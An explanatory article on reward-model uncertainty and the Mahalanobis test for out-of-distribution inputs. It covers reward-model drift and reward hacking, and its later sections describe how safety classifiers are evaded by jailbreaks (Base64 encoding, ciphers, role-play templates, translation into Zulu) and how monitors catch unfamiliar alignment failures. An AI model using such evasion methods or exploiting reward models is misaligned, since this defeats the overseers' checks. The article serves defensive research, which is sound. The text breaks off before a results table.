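# Reward-model uncertainty, distance from the training data, and the Mahalanobis test for out-of-distribution inputs

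## What are a reward model's training distribution and its epistemic uncertainty?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that scores the response's quality. Developers train it on comparisons that people or other AI systems have made between responses. Its scores then stand in for human judgement. A system can generate several responses and keep the highest-scoring one, or developers can train a language model to produce responses that score well. This training is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

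A reward model, like any network fitted to examples, can fail on inputs unlike its training data, which are called out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), an early research agenda for the field, described this problem and proposed detecting OOD inputs so that a system could defer to a human operator on them. Researchers look for such inputs with two signals. Epistemic uncertainty is the part of a model's uncertainty that comes from limited data, and researchers usually estimate it by training several reward models and taking the variance of their scores. The Mahalanobis distance measures how far an input lies from the average training input, scaled by the spread of the data in each direction. The two signals can disagree, and neither is the same as the error in the reward.

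### Learning a score from comparisons

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes a method that much later work also uses. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine responses to each prompt. Each pair of responses in a ranking counted as one comparison, so nine responses gave 36. The reward model was a language model with its final, word-predicting layer replaced by a layer with a single output.

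Training rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. For a prompt x and two responses y and y′, it sets

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

The difference between two scores is therefore the log odds that a labeller prefers one response to the other. A difference of 0 means a 50% chance, 1 means about 73%, and 3 means about 95%. Training adjusts the network to minimise the average of −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)) over the data, where y⁺ is the response the labeller preferred and y⁻ is the other response.

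This loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 5 to every score changes nothing. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) point out in *Helping or Herding?* that the constant can also differ from prompt to prompt, since for any function C(x), the scores r(x, y) + C(x) fit the comparisons exactly as well as r(x, y). A single score therefore has no absolute meaning until someone fixes the zero point. InstructGPT's developers fixed it by shifting the scores so that their labellers' responses had an average score of zero. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, instead set the average score of the untrained policy's responses to zero.

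The offset C(x) matters little with one reward model, but it can inflate the variance across several. Suppose one model gives two responses the scores 2 and 1, and another gives them 7 and 6. Both predict the same preference with 73% confidence, yet the standard deviation of the scores on each response is about 3.5. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models from ETH Zurich, warns that practitioners often overlook this and get inflated uncertainty estimates. Subtracting each model's overall mean score does not fix the problem, because C(x) can vary with the prompt. Eisenstein and colleagues add a small penalty on (r(x, y⁺) + r(x, y⁻))² during training, which pulls the mean score of each pair towards zero. Without a step like this, an ensemble's variance may largely reflect arbitrary offsets.

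### The training distribution, and how a policy leaves it

A reward model's training distribution is the distribution of prompts and responses from which its comparisons came. InstructGPT's prompts came mostly from customers of OpenAI's public interface, and labellers wrote some of the others. Over 96% of the data was in English. Most of the responses came from language models that had just undergone supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. A legal question in Finnish has low probability under such a distribution, and so does an answer in a style those models rarely produced.

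Distance methods compare texts by their features, the vectors of numbers that a network computes for its inputs, usually at or near its last layer. In *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment* (2025), as in most designs, the reward is a weighted sum of such features, φᵀe(x, y), where e(x, y) is the feature vector for the prompt x and response y together and φ holds the learned weights. Two texts with the same features get the same score, even if their wording is very different. Two texts whose features are far apart can also get the same score, because the score doesn't change when the features move at right angles to φ.

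The policy is the language model that developers train against the reward. It starts out as the supervised model, so its first responses resemble those in the comparisons, and each update shifts it towards responses that score higher. Gao and colleagues tracked this drift with the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how differently two models spread probability over possible responses. In their runs, the divergence rose throughout training, roughly with the square of the number of steps when nothing limited it. Developers usually limit it by subtracting a multiple of the divergence from the reward. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) expresses the same idea as a constraint, maximising the learned reward while keeping the average divergence below K. The divergence compares whole distributions, so detecting whether a particular response is unfamiliar requires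 a signal computed for each input.

*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) observes that a reward model is typically inaccurate outside its training distribution, and that the policy learns to produce responses there. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, explain why more data of the same kind does not solve this. Even with unlimited comparisons between the initial policy's responses, a network that cannot represent human preferences perfectly will learn the compromise that works best on average for those responses. A later policy produces a different mix of responses, on which the original reward model does no better than one fitted to that mix, and usually does worse.

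As a remedy that needs no new labels, they tested retraining the reward model with extra weight on the old comparisons whose responses the current policy would be likely to produce. For a one-billion-parameter summarisation model, the share of summaries that a stronger reward model preferred to the reference rose from 62.9% to 73.6%. Part of that gain comes from measuring the KL penalty from a more recent policy. In a separate single-run comparison, ordinary training reached 59.6%, a version that made only this change and kept the old reward model reached 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%, which leaves about a third of the improvement for the reweighting.

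Drift does not always make the reward less accurate. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a small language model was trained for 100 steps on questions with known answers, and the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the true rate of correct answers throughout. The reward was a judge's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct, rather than a Bradley-Terry score, and the run was short. The result shows that drift need not produce growing error, but it is weak evidence about how often it does.

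### Unfamiliar prompts and unfamiliar responses

A reward model's input consists of a prompt and a response, and either can be unfamiliar. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) treats out-of-distribution contexts and out-of-distribution outputs as separate cases. During RLHF, the prompts usually come from much the same pool as those in the comparison data, so the unfamiliar part tends to be the response. Unfamiliar prompts tend to appear after release, when users write their own.

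LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023), in *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, measured the effects separately. They took an open reward model whose training data included English summaries with human preferences, and translated the prompts, the responses or both into French, Spanish and German. The accuracy column gives the share of pairs in which the response that people preferred gets the higher score. The other column gives the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. To compute it, researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, often ten, take the absolute difference between mean confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average these differences, weighting each bin by its number of predictions. If a model is right on 80 of the 100 pairs to which it gives 80% confidence, that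 bin adds nothing to the ECE.

| Prompts | Responses | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% |

Translating the responses reduced accuracy more than three times as much as translating the prompts. The Bradley-Terry model may partly explain this. Both responses share the prompt, so anything the prompt contributes on its own cancels out of the difference between their rewards. This reward model's rankings may also have depended little on the text being summarised, since LeVine and colleagues found that even completely random prompts reduced accuracy less than they expected.

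Inputs can differ from the training distribution slightly (near-OOD) or greatly (far-OOD). To vary the degree, LeVine and colleagues randomly inserted, deleted or replaced words, raising the probability in steps. When they lightly scrambled the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, leaving the model overconfident. Under heavy scrambling, confidence fell as well, and calibration became better than on clean text. But good calibration doesn't make the model useful, because a model that is 50% confident and right half the time is perfectly calibrated and useless. LeVine and colleagues also caution that the original preference labels may not apply to such garbled text. These results suggest that near-OOD inputs are more dangerous, because the model's confidence is the least reliable sign of error there.

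### Uncertainty from missing data and from disagreement

A reward model can have low confidence for two different reasons. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or disagreement in the labels. If two summaries are equally accurate but one is terse and the other chatty, labellers will split according to taste, and collecting more labels will only measure the split more precisely. Lou, Yan and colleagues (2024) note in *Uncertainty-aware Reward Model* that this uncertainty also arises within individuals, because preferences shift with mood and context. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the training data. Suppose a reward model fitted only to summaries has to compare two computer programs, one of which does not run. Programmers would agree at once about which is better, but the model is uncertain because its data contained no such cases. Training it on more comparisons between programs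 would help.

Aleatoric uncertainty is large in preference data. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that the labellers who produced its training data agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time.

*RewardUQ* gives a standard way to split the total. Let each model in an ensemble assign a probability p to the event that a labeller prefers the first response. Then

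total variance of the label = Var(p) + mean of p(1 − p),

with both terms taken across the ensemble. The variance of p is the epistemic part, and the mean of p(1 − p) is the aleatoric part. If every model gives 50%, the epistemic part is 0 and the aleatoric part 0.25. If half the models give 95% and the other half 5%, the average prediction is again 50% and the total again 0.25, but now about 0.20 of it is epistemic. A single averaged probability cannot distinguish a matter of taste from a gap in the data.

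"Variance" can therefore mean different things. The usual Bradley-Terry assumption is that the underlying reward is a fixed number and all the noise is in the labels, so the spread of scores across an ensemble estimates only epistemic uncertainty. Lou and colleagues instead have each reward model output a mean and a variance for every score. That variance represents human disagreement, while disagreement among several such models represents epistemic uncertainty. They add that the two sources of uncertainty are usually hard to tell apart in practice.

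### Distance, variance and error

Distance is how far an input's features lie from the training features, and computing it doesn't involve the reward. Reward variance is the spread of the scores that several reward models, or a Bayesian posterior over one model's weights, give the same input. Reward error is the difference between the learned reward and the true reward, once both have the same zero point. For a pair of responses, it is simpler to check whether the model ranks them correctly. Anyone with the models and the training features can compute distance and variance on a new input, but computing error requires the true reward, which is unavailable when knowing the error would be useful.

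Experimenters get round this by using a gold reward in place of the true one. Gao and colleagues used a reward model with six billion parameters as the gold standard, had it label 100,000 pairs of responses, and trained smaller reward models on those labels. They could then get the "true" score of any response, however strange. But the gold model is a learned network with faults of its own, and because it always marked its higher-scoring response as preferred, the labels contained none of the human disagreement described above. Results with a gold reward may therefore overstate how well some methods would work with real, noisy labels.

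A reward model can score an input correctly even when the input is far from its training data. LeVine and colleagues tested a reward model trained on English data on French posts, each paired with two English summaries. It ranked the summaries correctly 70.3% of the time, almost as often as it did when the posts were also in English. The researchers suspect that multilingual pretraining gives a French text features close to those of its English counterpart. If so, the input is far from the training data as text but not in feature space, since distance depends on the features used to measure it.

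A reward model can also give the wrong score to an input that is close to its training data. When the posts and summaries were both ordinary English, the same model put more than a quarter of the pairs in the wrong order. Some of these mistakes reflect disagreement about which summary is better, since researchers who labelled summaries in the same line of work agreed with one another only about 73% of the time. Distance could not flag the misordered pairs either way, because they resemble the training data.

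Low variance doesn't guarantee an accurate score either. Eisenstein and colleagues give an example in which every member of an ensemble gives a good score to a long-winded reply that doesn't answer the user. An argument by Ackermann and colleagues suggests how this can happen even with plentiful data. If several networks of the same design train on more and more comparisons of the initial policy's responses, and a single compromise fits those comparisons best, all the networks will converge on it. Their variance then shrinks towards zero everywhere, but their shared error on a later policy's responses remains.

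### Measuring detection and agreement

Researchers test whether a signal detects unfamiliar inputs by computing it on both in-distribution and OOD inputs. The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the signal is higher for a random OOD input than for a random in-distribution one, so 50% is no better than guessing and 100% is perfect separation. FPR@95 is the share of OOD inputs wrongly classified as in-distribution when the threshold accepts 95% of in-distribution inputs, so lower is better.

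LeVine and colleagues tried a simple detector, −log(e^r₀ + e^r₁), computed from the two reward scores of a pair. Its AUROC was 72.8% when only the responses were translated and 63.1% when only the prompts were. In both cases, a threshold that accepted 95% of in-distribution inputs also accepted about 71% of the OOD inputs. They do not discuss that the detector's level is partly arbitrary, because Bradley-Terry training uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding a constant C(x) to both scores leaves that difference unchanged but lowers the detector's output by C(x).

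AUROC can measure how well a signal separates unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, or how well it detects errors by separating misranked pairs from correctly ranked ones. A signal may do well on one task and badly on the other.

Spearman's rank correlation measures whether inputs with a larger distance also tend to have a larger variance. It replaces each value with its rank and correlates the ranks, so it doesn't matter that distance and variance have different units. It is 1 when the orders match, −1 when one reverses the other, and near 0 when they are unrelated. Eisenstein and colleagues use the same statistic to compare how different reward models rank five responses to each prompt. The arbitrary constant C(x) shifts all five scores for a prompt equally, so it doesn't affect their order, but it can change the order when scores from different prompts are ranked together.

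## How does the Mahalanobis-distance test work?

The Mahalanobis test works on a finished reward model and needs no examples of unfamiliar inputs. It has five steps:

1. Run a sample of the training inputs through the reward model and record the hidden states.
2. Reduce each input's hidden states to one feature vector z, by choosing a layer and a way of combining the tokens (pooling).
3. Compute the mean μ of these vectors and their covariance matrix Σ, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair.
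4. Run the new input through the model, extract z in the same way, and compute D² = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ).
5. Flag the input as OOD if D² is above a threshold.

Some authors call D² the Mahalanobis distance, and others use that name for its square root. Both put inputs in the same order, so the choice doesn't affect the test.

### An example in two dimensions

Suppose the feature vector has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 1, and the correlation between them is 0.9. For a point (a, b), the formula becomes

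D² = (a² − 1.8ab + b²) / 0.19.

Suppose two features each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The points (1, 1) and (1, −1) are both at a Euclidean distance of about 1.41 from the mean, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 0.2/0.19 = 1.05 and 3.8/0.19 = 20. Checking each coordinate separately would not flag either point, because every coordinate is only one standard deviation from its mean. The point (1, −1) is unusual because the two features usually rise and fall together, and here one is high while the other is low.

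If the features follow a Gaussian distribution, D² follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are features. With two features, 99% of training inputs have a D² below 9.21, so a test with that threshold flags (1, −1) and accepts (1, 1). Only about one training input in 22,000 would have a D² as large as that of (1, −1).

The eigenvectors of Σ, which are the directions along which the data vary without correlation, give the same result. Here the variance is 1.9 along the diagonal through (1, 1) and 0.1 along the diagonal through (1, −1). Both points have a squared length of 2, so their squared distances are 2/1.9 and 2/0.1. In general, D² is the sum of l²/λ over all the eigenvectors, where l is the input's distance from the mean along that direction and λ is the variance along it. For a network with thousands of features, the sum has thousands of terms, and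 directions with very small variance can dominate it.

### Choosing the features

The sample in step 1 determines what counts as familiar. For a reward model, it should include both rejected and preferred responses, since the model learned its scores from both. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) instead computes μ and Σ from responses that the supervised model wrote before reinforcement learning began. The resulting distance measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point. It approximates distance from the reward model's training data only if the comparisons came from similar responses.

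Mistakes in the fitting data can invert the test's rankings. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark in which the fitting data still included a category labelled OOD. The detector ranked examples from that category as familiar, with an AUROC of 32.6%. When the category was left out of training, the AUROC was 91.1%.

Researchers now usually compute the distance from only the last features before the output, as Müller and Hein (2025) report in *Mahalanobis++*. *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018), which brought the method to deep networks, found that earlier layers of an image classifier often detected unfamiliar images better. It combined the distances from all layers, with weights learned from validation samples. *Natural Attribute-based Shift Detection* (2021) leaves this step out,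 because finding the best weights requires explicit out-of-distribution data and the detector may be biased towards the kind it was tuned on.

The position in the text matters as much as the layer. Many reward models process text from left to right, so the hidden state at the end of the prompt doesn't depend on the response. A distance computed from it can flag an unfamiliar prompt before any response exists, but it cannot flag a strange response to an ordinary prompt, which is the more common problem during RLHF. The hidden state at the end of the response depends on both texts, and reward models usually compute the reward from it. A large distance there can come from either the prompt or the response, so it can help to compute both distances.

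Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, fit one Gaussian to the inputs and another to the reference outputs. Their summarisation and translation models have one component that encodes the input and another that writes the output. They represent each text by averaging the corresponding component's final-layer hidden states over all the tokens. Averaging uses the whole text but dilutes local oddities, so 20 strange tokens in a text of 1,000 make up only 2% of the average.

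### Class-conditional distances, and models without classes

Lee and colleagues designed their version for classifiers. They compute a separate mean μ_c for each class c, but only one covariance matrix, using how far each training example deviates from its own class mean. The score of a new input is its distance to the nearest class mean. Using one covariance matrix for all classes means it can be estimated from all the training data, which matters when each class has few examples.

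Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by linking it to the softmax function, which classifiers use to turn scores into class probabilities. If the features z of every class are Gaussian with the same covariance Σ, Bayes' rule gives class probabilities of exactly the softmax form, because the quadratic term zᵀΣ⁻¹z is the same for every class and cancels, leaving a score for each class that is linear in z. They conclude that the features of a trained softmax classifier might also be Gaussian, although such a classifier can have features with some other distribution. In support of the assumption, they found that assigning images to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the classifier.

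"A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks" got its best detection results by adding two steps to the Mahalanobis distance. It tested a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories, using pictures of house numbers as the out-of-distribution inputs. With thresholds that accepted 95% of the CIFAR-10 images, softmax confidence caught 32.5% of the house numbers and the Mahalanobis distance alone caught 54.5%. Combining distances from several layers of the network raised this to 91.5%, and also adjusting each image's pixels slightly to reduce its distance raised it to 96.4%. The pixel adjustment has no direct counterpart in text, which consists of discrete tokens.

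A reward model has no classes, because the same response can win one comparison and lose another. Researchers therefore usually fit a single Gaussian to all the features, as Miao and colleagues do.

The softmax argument has a counterpart for reward models, but it would support a Gaussian model of the difference between two responses' feature vectors, while the test needs one for the features of individual responses. Suppose the difference is Gaussian with mean m when people prefer the first response and −m when they prefer the second, with the same covariance S in both cases. The log odds of preferring the first response are then 2mᵀS⁻¹ times the difference, which is the Bradley-Terry model with a linear reward.

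A single Gaussian can also fit badly. For example, a feature might cluster around −3 for summaries and +3 for programs, with a standard deviation of 1 in each cluster, an overall mean of 0 and an overall variance of 10. An input at 0 then has a D² of 0, the lowest possible, although it is three standard deviations from the mean of either cluster and almost no training data lie there. A typical summary, at −3, has a D² of 0.9 and so appears less familiar than the input at 0. With a separate mean for each cluster, the input at 0 would have a D² of 9.

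*A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) compared a single Gaussian with the class-conditional distance on real data. The test used a classifier trained on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 categories, with CIFAR-10 as the OOD data. The class-conditional distance had an AUROC of 74.9%, while the single Gaussian had 52.9%, barely better than guessing. For text, *Rainproof* (Darrin, Piantanida and Colombo, 2022) tested whether features in text generators form a single cluster, as the one-Gaussian method assumes, and found that they do not.

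One possible remedy is to fit several Gaussians to unlabelled clusters. Müller and Hein report that this has worked in small experiments that changed how the network was trained, but that attempts to add it to already trained large-scale image classifiers have so far failed. Some refinements of the class-conditional method are also unavailable because they require classes. *MahaVar* (2026), for example, uses the pattern that familiar images are much closer to one class mean than to the others.

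### Subtracting a background distance

D² sums over every direction, so random variation in uninformative directions can hide a clear difference in a few others, especially for near-OOD inputs. Ren and colleagues (2021) demonstrated the problem with 1,024 simulated features. Two training classes had means of −1 and +1 in one feature, the OOD inputs had means of −3 and +3 in that feature, and all inputs had a mean of 0 in the other 1,023. The standard deviation was 0.25 throughout.

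In the informative feature, a typical OOD input lies 8 standard deviations from the nearest class mean, which adds 64 to D². The other features together add about 1,023 to every input's D², and this amount varies across inputs with a standard deviation of about 45. A difference that would be easy to detect from the informative feature alone is therefore only about 1.4 standard deviations of the variation from the other features. The AUROC was 83.1%.

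Their solution, the relative Mahalanobis distance, subtracts a background distance:

relative distance to class k = D²_k − D²_0,

where D²_0 is the squared distance to a single Gaussian fitted to the whole training set without regard to class. The input's score is the smallest relative distance over the classes. In the 1,023 uninformative features, the class Gaussians and the background Gaussian are nearly identical, so their contributions cancel. In the informative feature, the background is much wider because it spans both classes, and the subtraction removes only about 9 of the 64. The relative distance separated familiar from unfamiliar inputs perfectly.

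With CIFAR-100 as the familiar data and CIFAR-10 as the unfamiliar data, the two sets of images differed mostly in the 120 directions with the largest variance. Subtracting the background distance raised the AUROC from 75.0% to 81.1%. Ren and colleagues also tried keeping only the highest-variance directions. This reached 79.7% at best, and finding the best number of directions to keep required OOD examples.

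The advantage can disappear after fine-tuning. With a pre-trained image model, subtraction raised the AUROC on the same task from 67.2% to 79.9%. After the researchers fine-tuned the model on CIFAR-100, the plain distance reached 94.4% and the relative distance 93.1%. They conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the uninformative features. Developers also fine-tune reward models, using preferences, so subtraction may help less with these models than with a general-purpose language model, although preference training could keep different features.

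A single-Gaussian test can't use this version unchanged. With only one class, the class Gaussian and the background Gaussian are the same, so the relative distance is zero for every input and the background must come from other data. In their 2022 paper, Ren and colleagues fitted one Gaussian to 10,000 of their summarisation model's training examples and another to 10,000 examples from C4, a large collection of English web text. They then subtracted the C4 distance from the training distance. A text that would be unusual in any collection is far from both Gaussians, and the subtraction removes much of that shared distance. The remainder reflects whether the text fits the training data or general web text better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), a simplified relative distance also beat the plain distance at every layer and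 model size tested.

Ren and colleagues interpret a negative relative distance as a sign that the text belongs to the training domain, and a positive one as a sign that it is OOD. This comes from a likelihood ratio. If p is the density of the training Gaussian and p₀ that of the background, then

log p(z) − log p₀(z) = −½(D² − D²_0) + ½ log(|Σ₀| / |Σ|),

where |Σ| is the determinant of the covariance matrix. The last term is the same for every input, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking, but it does shift the point at which the two densities are equal. A relative distance of zero is therefore not a natural threshold.

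An outside background, such as web text, can also be narrower than the training distribution in some directions. The class-conditional version avoids this because its background covariance is the shared class covariance plus the spread between the class means. Suppose that in some direction both distributions have a mean of 0, but the training features have a standard deviation of 2 and the background features 1. An input at 10 then contributes 25 − 100 = −75 to the relative distance, so it looks extremely familiar even though it is five standard deviations from the training mean. Checking the plain distance as well would catch such cases.

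### Estimating a covariance in thousands of dimensions

A language model with seven billion parameters typically has hidden vectors of about 4,096 numbers, and their covariance matrix has 8.4 million distinct entries. If there are no more training examples than features, some directions have no variance in the sample, so the matrix has no inverse and the formula would divide by zero. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, set aside 1,000 queries per dataset to fit estimators of this kind on models with 7 to 13 billion parameters. If each query gives one 4,096-dimensional vector, the ordinary covariance matrix of 1,000 queries has no inverse, so the test needs fewer features or a modified covariance.

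Having more examples than features makes the calculation possible but doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Suppose the features are Gaussian and the test is fitted to 10,000 examples with 4,096 features each. Standard results on sample covariances give an average D² of about 4,096 for the examples used in fitting, but about 6,940 for new inputs from the same distribution. The fitted covariance matrix underestimates the variance in some directions, and dividing by those underestimates inflates D² for new inputs. They would therefore seem unfamiliar only because they weren't used in the fitting. Ren and colleagues had 100,000 examples for 512 features in their translation model, and by the same calculation the inflation is only about 0.5%.

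Shrinkage reduces this problem by mixing the estimated covariance with a simpler matrix. A common form is

Σ_α = (1 − α)Σ + αvI,

where v is the average variance of the features, I is the identity matrix and α lies between 0 and 1. This raises the smallest variances, lowers the largest and makes the matrix invertible. At α = 1, only a multiple of the Euclidean distance remains.

In the two-dimensional example, shrinkage with α = 0.1 reduces the correlation from 0.9 to 0.81. The squared distance of (1, −1) falls from 20 to 10.5, while that of (1, 1) rises from 1.05 to 1.10. At α = 0.2, the squared distance of (1, −1) is 7.1, which is below the cut-off of 9.21, so the test no longer flags it. Shrinkage makes the distances more stable but can make the test miss inputs that depart from the usual correlations.

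The Ledoit-Wolf method chooses α from the data to minimise the expected squared error of the estimated matrix. *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance* (2026) compares it with the unmodified covariance, a fixed α of 0.1 and another small-sample estimator, on text features with 768 dimensions. The alternatives can each replace the ordinary covariance without any other change to the test. But a more accurate covariance doesn't necessarily improve detection, because Ledoit-Wolf chooses α without regard to which inputs the test must catch.

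Shrinkage also cannot fix every weakness of the distance. *Decodable but Not Detectable* considers unfamiliar inputs that differ mainly along directions where the training features already vary a lot. D² divides by that large variance, so the difference counts for little. Shrinkage raises the small variances, which reduces the noise from other directions, but a step along a high-variance direction still never counts for more than an equal step along a low-variance one. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) instead adjusts the covariance dynamically. On a near-OOD image benchmark, this raised the average AUROC of the class-conditional distance from 68.8% to 79.8%, so the geometry of the covariance can matter a great deal, at least for images.

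### When the features are not Gaussian

The distance formula works for any features with an invertible covariance, but interpreting the distance as a probability depends on the Gaussian assumption. Müller and Hein tested that assumption on image classifiers. If high-dimensional features were Gaussian, the lengths of the feature vectors in each class would cluster tightly around one value. In the models where the Mahalanobis test worked poorly, the lengths varied much more, both within and between classes, and the features had heavy tails (many more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution would have).

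The Mahalanobis distance can depend on the length of the feature vector. In one model, inputs with longer vectors had larger distances, whether or not they were familiar. A plain black image can produce weak activations and therefore a short vector, so the test may accept it. To correct this, Müller and Hein divide every feature vector by its length before computing the mean and covariance, which consistently improved detection across 44 image models.

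Normalising the feature vectors carries a risk for reward models. When the reward is a weighted sum of the features, doubling the length of the feature vector doubles the reward, apart from any constant term. A response could therefore get an extreme score because its feature vector is unusually long, even if the vector points in a familiar direction. Its distance after normalisation would be ordinary, because normalisation removes informative differences in length along with the unwanted ones. Computing the distance without normalisation, or checking the vector's length separately, would still reveal the unusual length.

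### Setting the threshold

The chi-squared distribution gives a threshold without any further data. *A Distance-based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) derives this distribution from the Gaussian assumption and uses its critical values to separate normal states from outliers. Miao and colleagues apply the same reasoning to reward-model features. They convert each response's D² into a p-value, the probability that a Gaussian input would lie at least that far from the mean, and flag responses whose p-value is below a level such as 0.01. They measure reward hacking by the share of responses flagged, which they call the Mahalanobis Outlier Probability.

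The chi-squared cut-off works in two dimensions with a known covariance, but it is fragile with thousands of features. For 4,096 features, the chi-squared distribution has a mean of 4,096 and a standard deviation of about 91, so the 99% cut-off is about 4,310, 5% above the mean. If the true variances were 10% larger than the estimates, familiar inputs would have an average squared distance of about 4,506, and the test would flag nearly all of them. The same would happen with the fit to 10,000 examples described above, where new inputs average 6,940.

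Miao and colleagues make their reference features closer to Gaussian by keeping only those inside a high-probability ellipsoid. Their reward model also compresses its features in a way that favours a Gaussian shape. But discarding the outlying reference responses tends to shrink the estimated covariance, which increases the distance of every response tested later. The p-values can then be too small even for ordinary responses.

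Setting the threshold at an empirical quantile avoids the Gaussian assumption. The developer sets aside some in-distribution inputs, computes their distances with the μ and Σ fitted to the rest, and picks a threshold that most of them fall below. With 1,000 held-out inputs and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is the 991st smallest distance. A new input from the same distribution then has at most a 1% chance of exceeding it, averaged over possible held-out samples. For any particular sample, the rate typically differs from this average by about 0.3 percentage points. The held-out inputs must not be used in the fitting, or their distances will be too small for the reason given above. The relative distance needs an empirical threshold in any case, because the difference between two squared distances does not generally follow a chi-squared distribution.

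Researchers choose the target rate, and when comparing detectors they often accept 95% of in-distribution inputs, as Müller and Hein do. Darrin and colleagues require only that at least 80% pass, because even carefully prepared datasets can contain many outliers. Either rule controls how often the test rejects in-distribution inputs. The share of out-of-distribution inputs it catches depends on how much their distances overlap with those of in-distribution inputs, which can't be determined from in-distribution data alone.

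## How well does the test find unfamiliar prompts in language models?

In experiments on language models, the Mahalanobis test has detected nearly all text in an unexpected language and most text in an unusual format. It is much worse at detecting conversations that look ordinary but go wrong in a new way, and in a comparison of 46 uncertainty scores it was among the weakest signals of false answers. Most of this evidence comes from classifiers and text generators, which have features similar to those of reward models but were trained on other tasks.

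### Early results on text

The test had an early success in intent detection, where a system sorts each user request into one of a fixed set of categories, such as checking a balance or cancelling a card, and must also notice requests that fit none of them. A classifier's confidence is a poor guide here, because its probabilities must add up to 100% over the known categories even when none applies. Podolskiy and colleagues (2021) found that Mahalanobis distance outperformed methods based on those probabilities or on likelihood ratios, according to *How is BERT surprised?* (2021), a study of linguistic anomalies in language models.

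Text generators have no such categories, so the usual alternative is perplexity. Perplexity is high when a model gives low probability to the words of a text. In a 2022 study of summarisation and translation, Ren and colleagues found that perplexity detected unfamiliar inputs poorly and that the relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. Perplexity still helped to predict the quality of an output, so they combined the two for selective generation, in which a system withholds the outputs most likely to be bad.

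Later comparisons are less one-sided. *Research and application of Transformer based anomaly detection model* (2024), a literature review, concludes that Mahalanobis distance has some advantage on current language models but no absolute lead. One study it covers found the distance only slightly better than cosine distance, which compares only the directions of feature vectors. *Text-ADBench* (2025) compares anomaly detectors on features from large language models. It reports that performance depended heavily on the quality of the features, and that deep-learning detectors did no better than simple ones, such as those that measure the distance to the nearest training examples.

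### Unfamiliar inputs to safety classifiers

*AdaptiveGuard* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) applied the test to a safety classifier, a model that labels users' prompts as safe or unsafe. Such classifiers can fail badly on new formats. Llama Guard, a widely used one, blocked 72 of 100 plainly worded unsafe requests but only 12 of the same 100 when they were encoded in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters and digits. If a separate test can flag these prompts as unfamiliar, developers can retrain the classifier on them.

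The researchers trained a small language model, GPT-2, on about 19,000 ordinary prompts and measured each new prompt's distance to the nearer of two means, one for safe prompts and one for unsafe ones. They ran the test on 1,050 jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round a model's safety training) and 954 ordinary prompts. The jailbreaks used ten methods, including ciphers, Base64, role-play templates and translation into Zulu. The test detected 95.5% of them, and 96.8% of the prompts it flagged were jailbreaks. It had a higher combined score on these two measures than an energy score, a likelihood ratio or the variance across an ensemble.

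These percentages imply that the test also flagged about 33 of the ordinary prompts, or 3.5%. The researchers set the threshold at the 99th percentile of the training distances, which should give a false-alarm rate of 1%. Setting the threshold on the same inputs used to fit the Gaussian tends to produce more false alarms than expected.

The result probably overstates how well the test would find new attacks. Yang and colleagues trained the model to separate its outputs for ordinary prompts from its outputs for 17,176 other jailbreaks. They also limited the ordinary training prompts to those shorter than 100 characters, whereas several of the attacks wrap a short request in a long template. A detector that only counted characters might therefore have caught many of the attacks.

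Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, ran a harder test. They trained guard models on about 85,000 conversations to read a whole conversation and estimate the probability that it is unsafe. They left seven kinds of failure out of this data and tested whether the guard models could recognise them. To add the Mahalanobis test, they fitted a Gaussian to the guard model's last-layer features on safe training conversations. They then measured each new conversation's distance from this Gaussian and added a multiple of that distance to the guard model's score. They chose the multiple and the threshold without using any of the seven failures, and the threshold let 99% of safe, familiar conversations pass.

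The table gives the share of unsafe conversations caught with Gemma 2 9B, a model with nine billion parameters.

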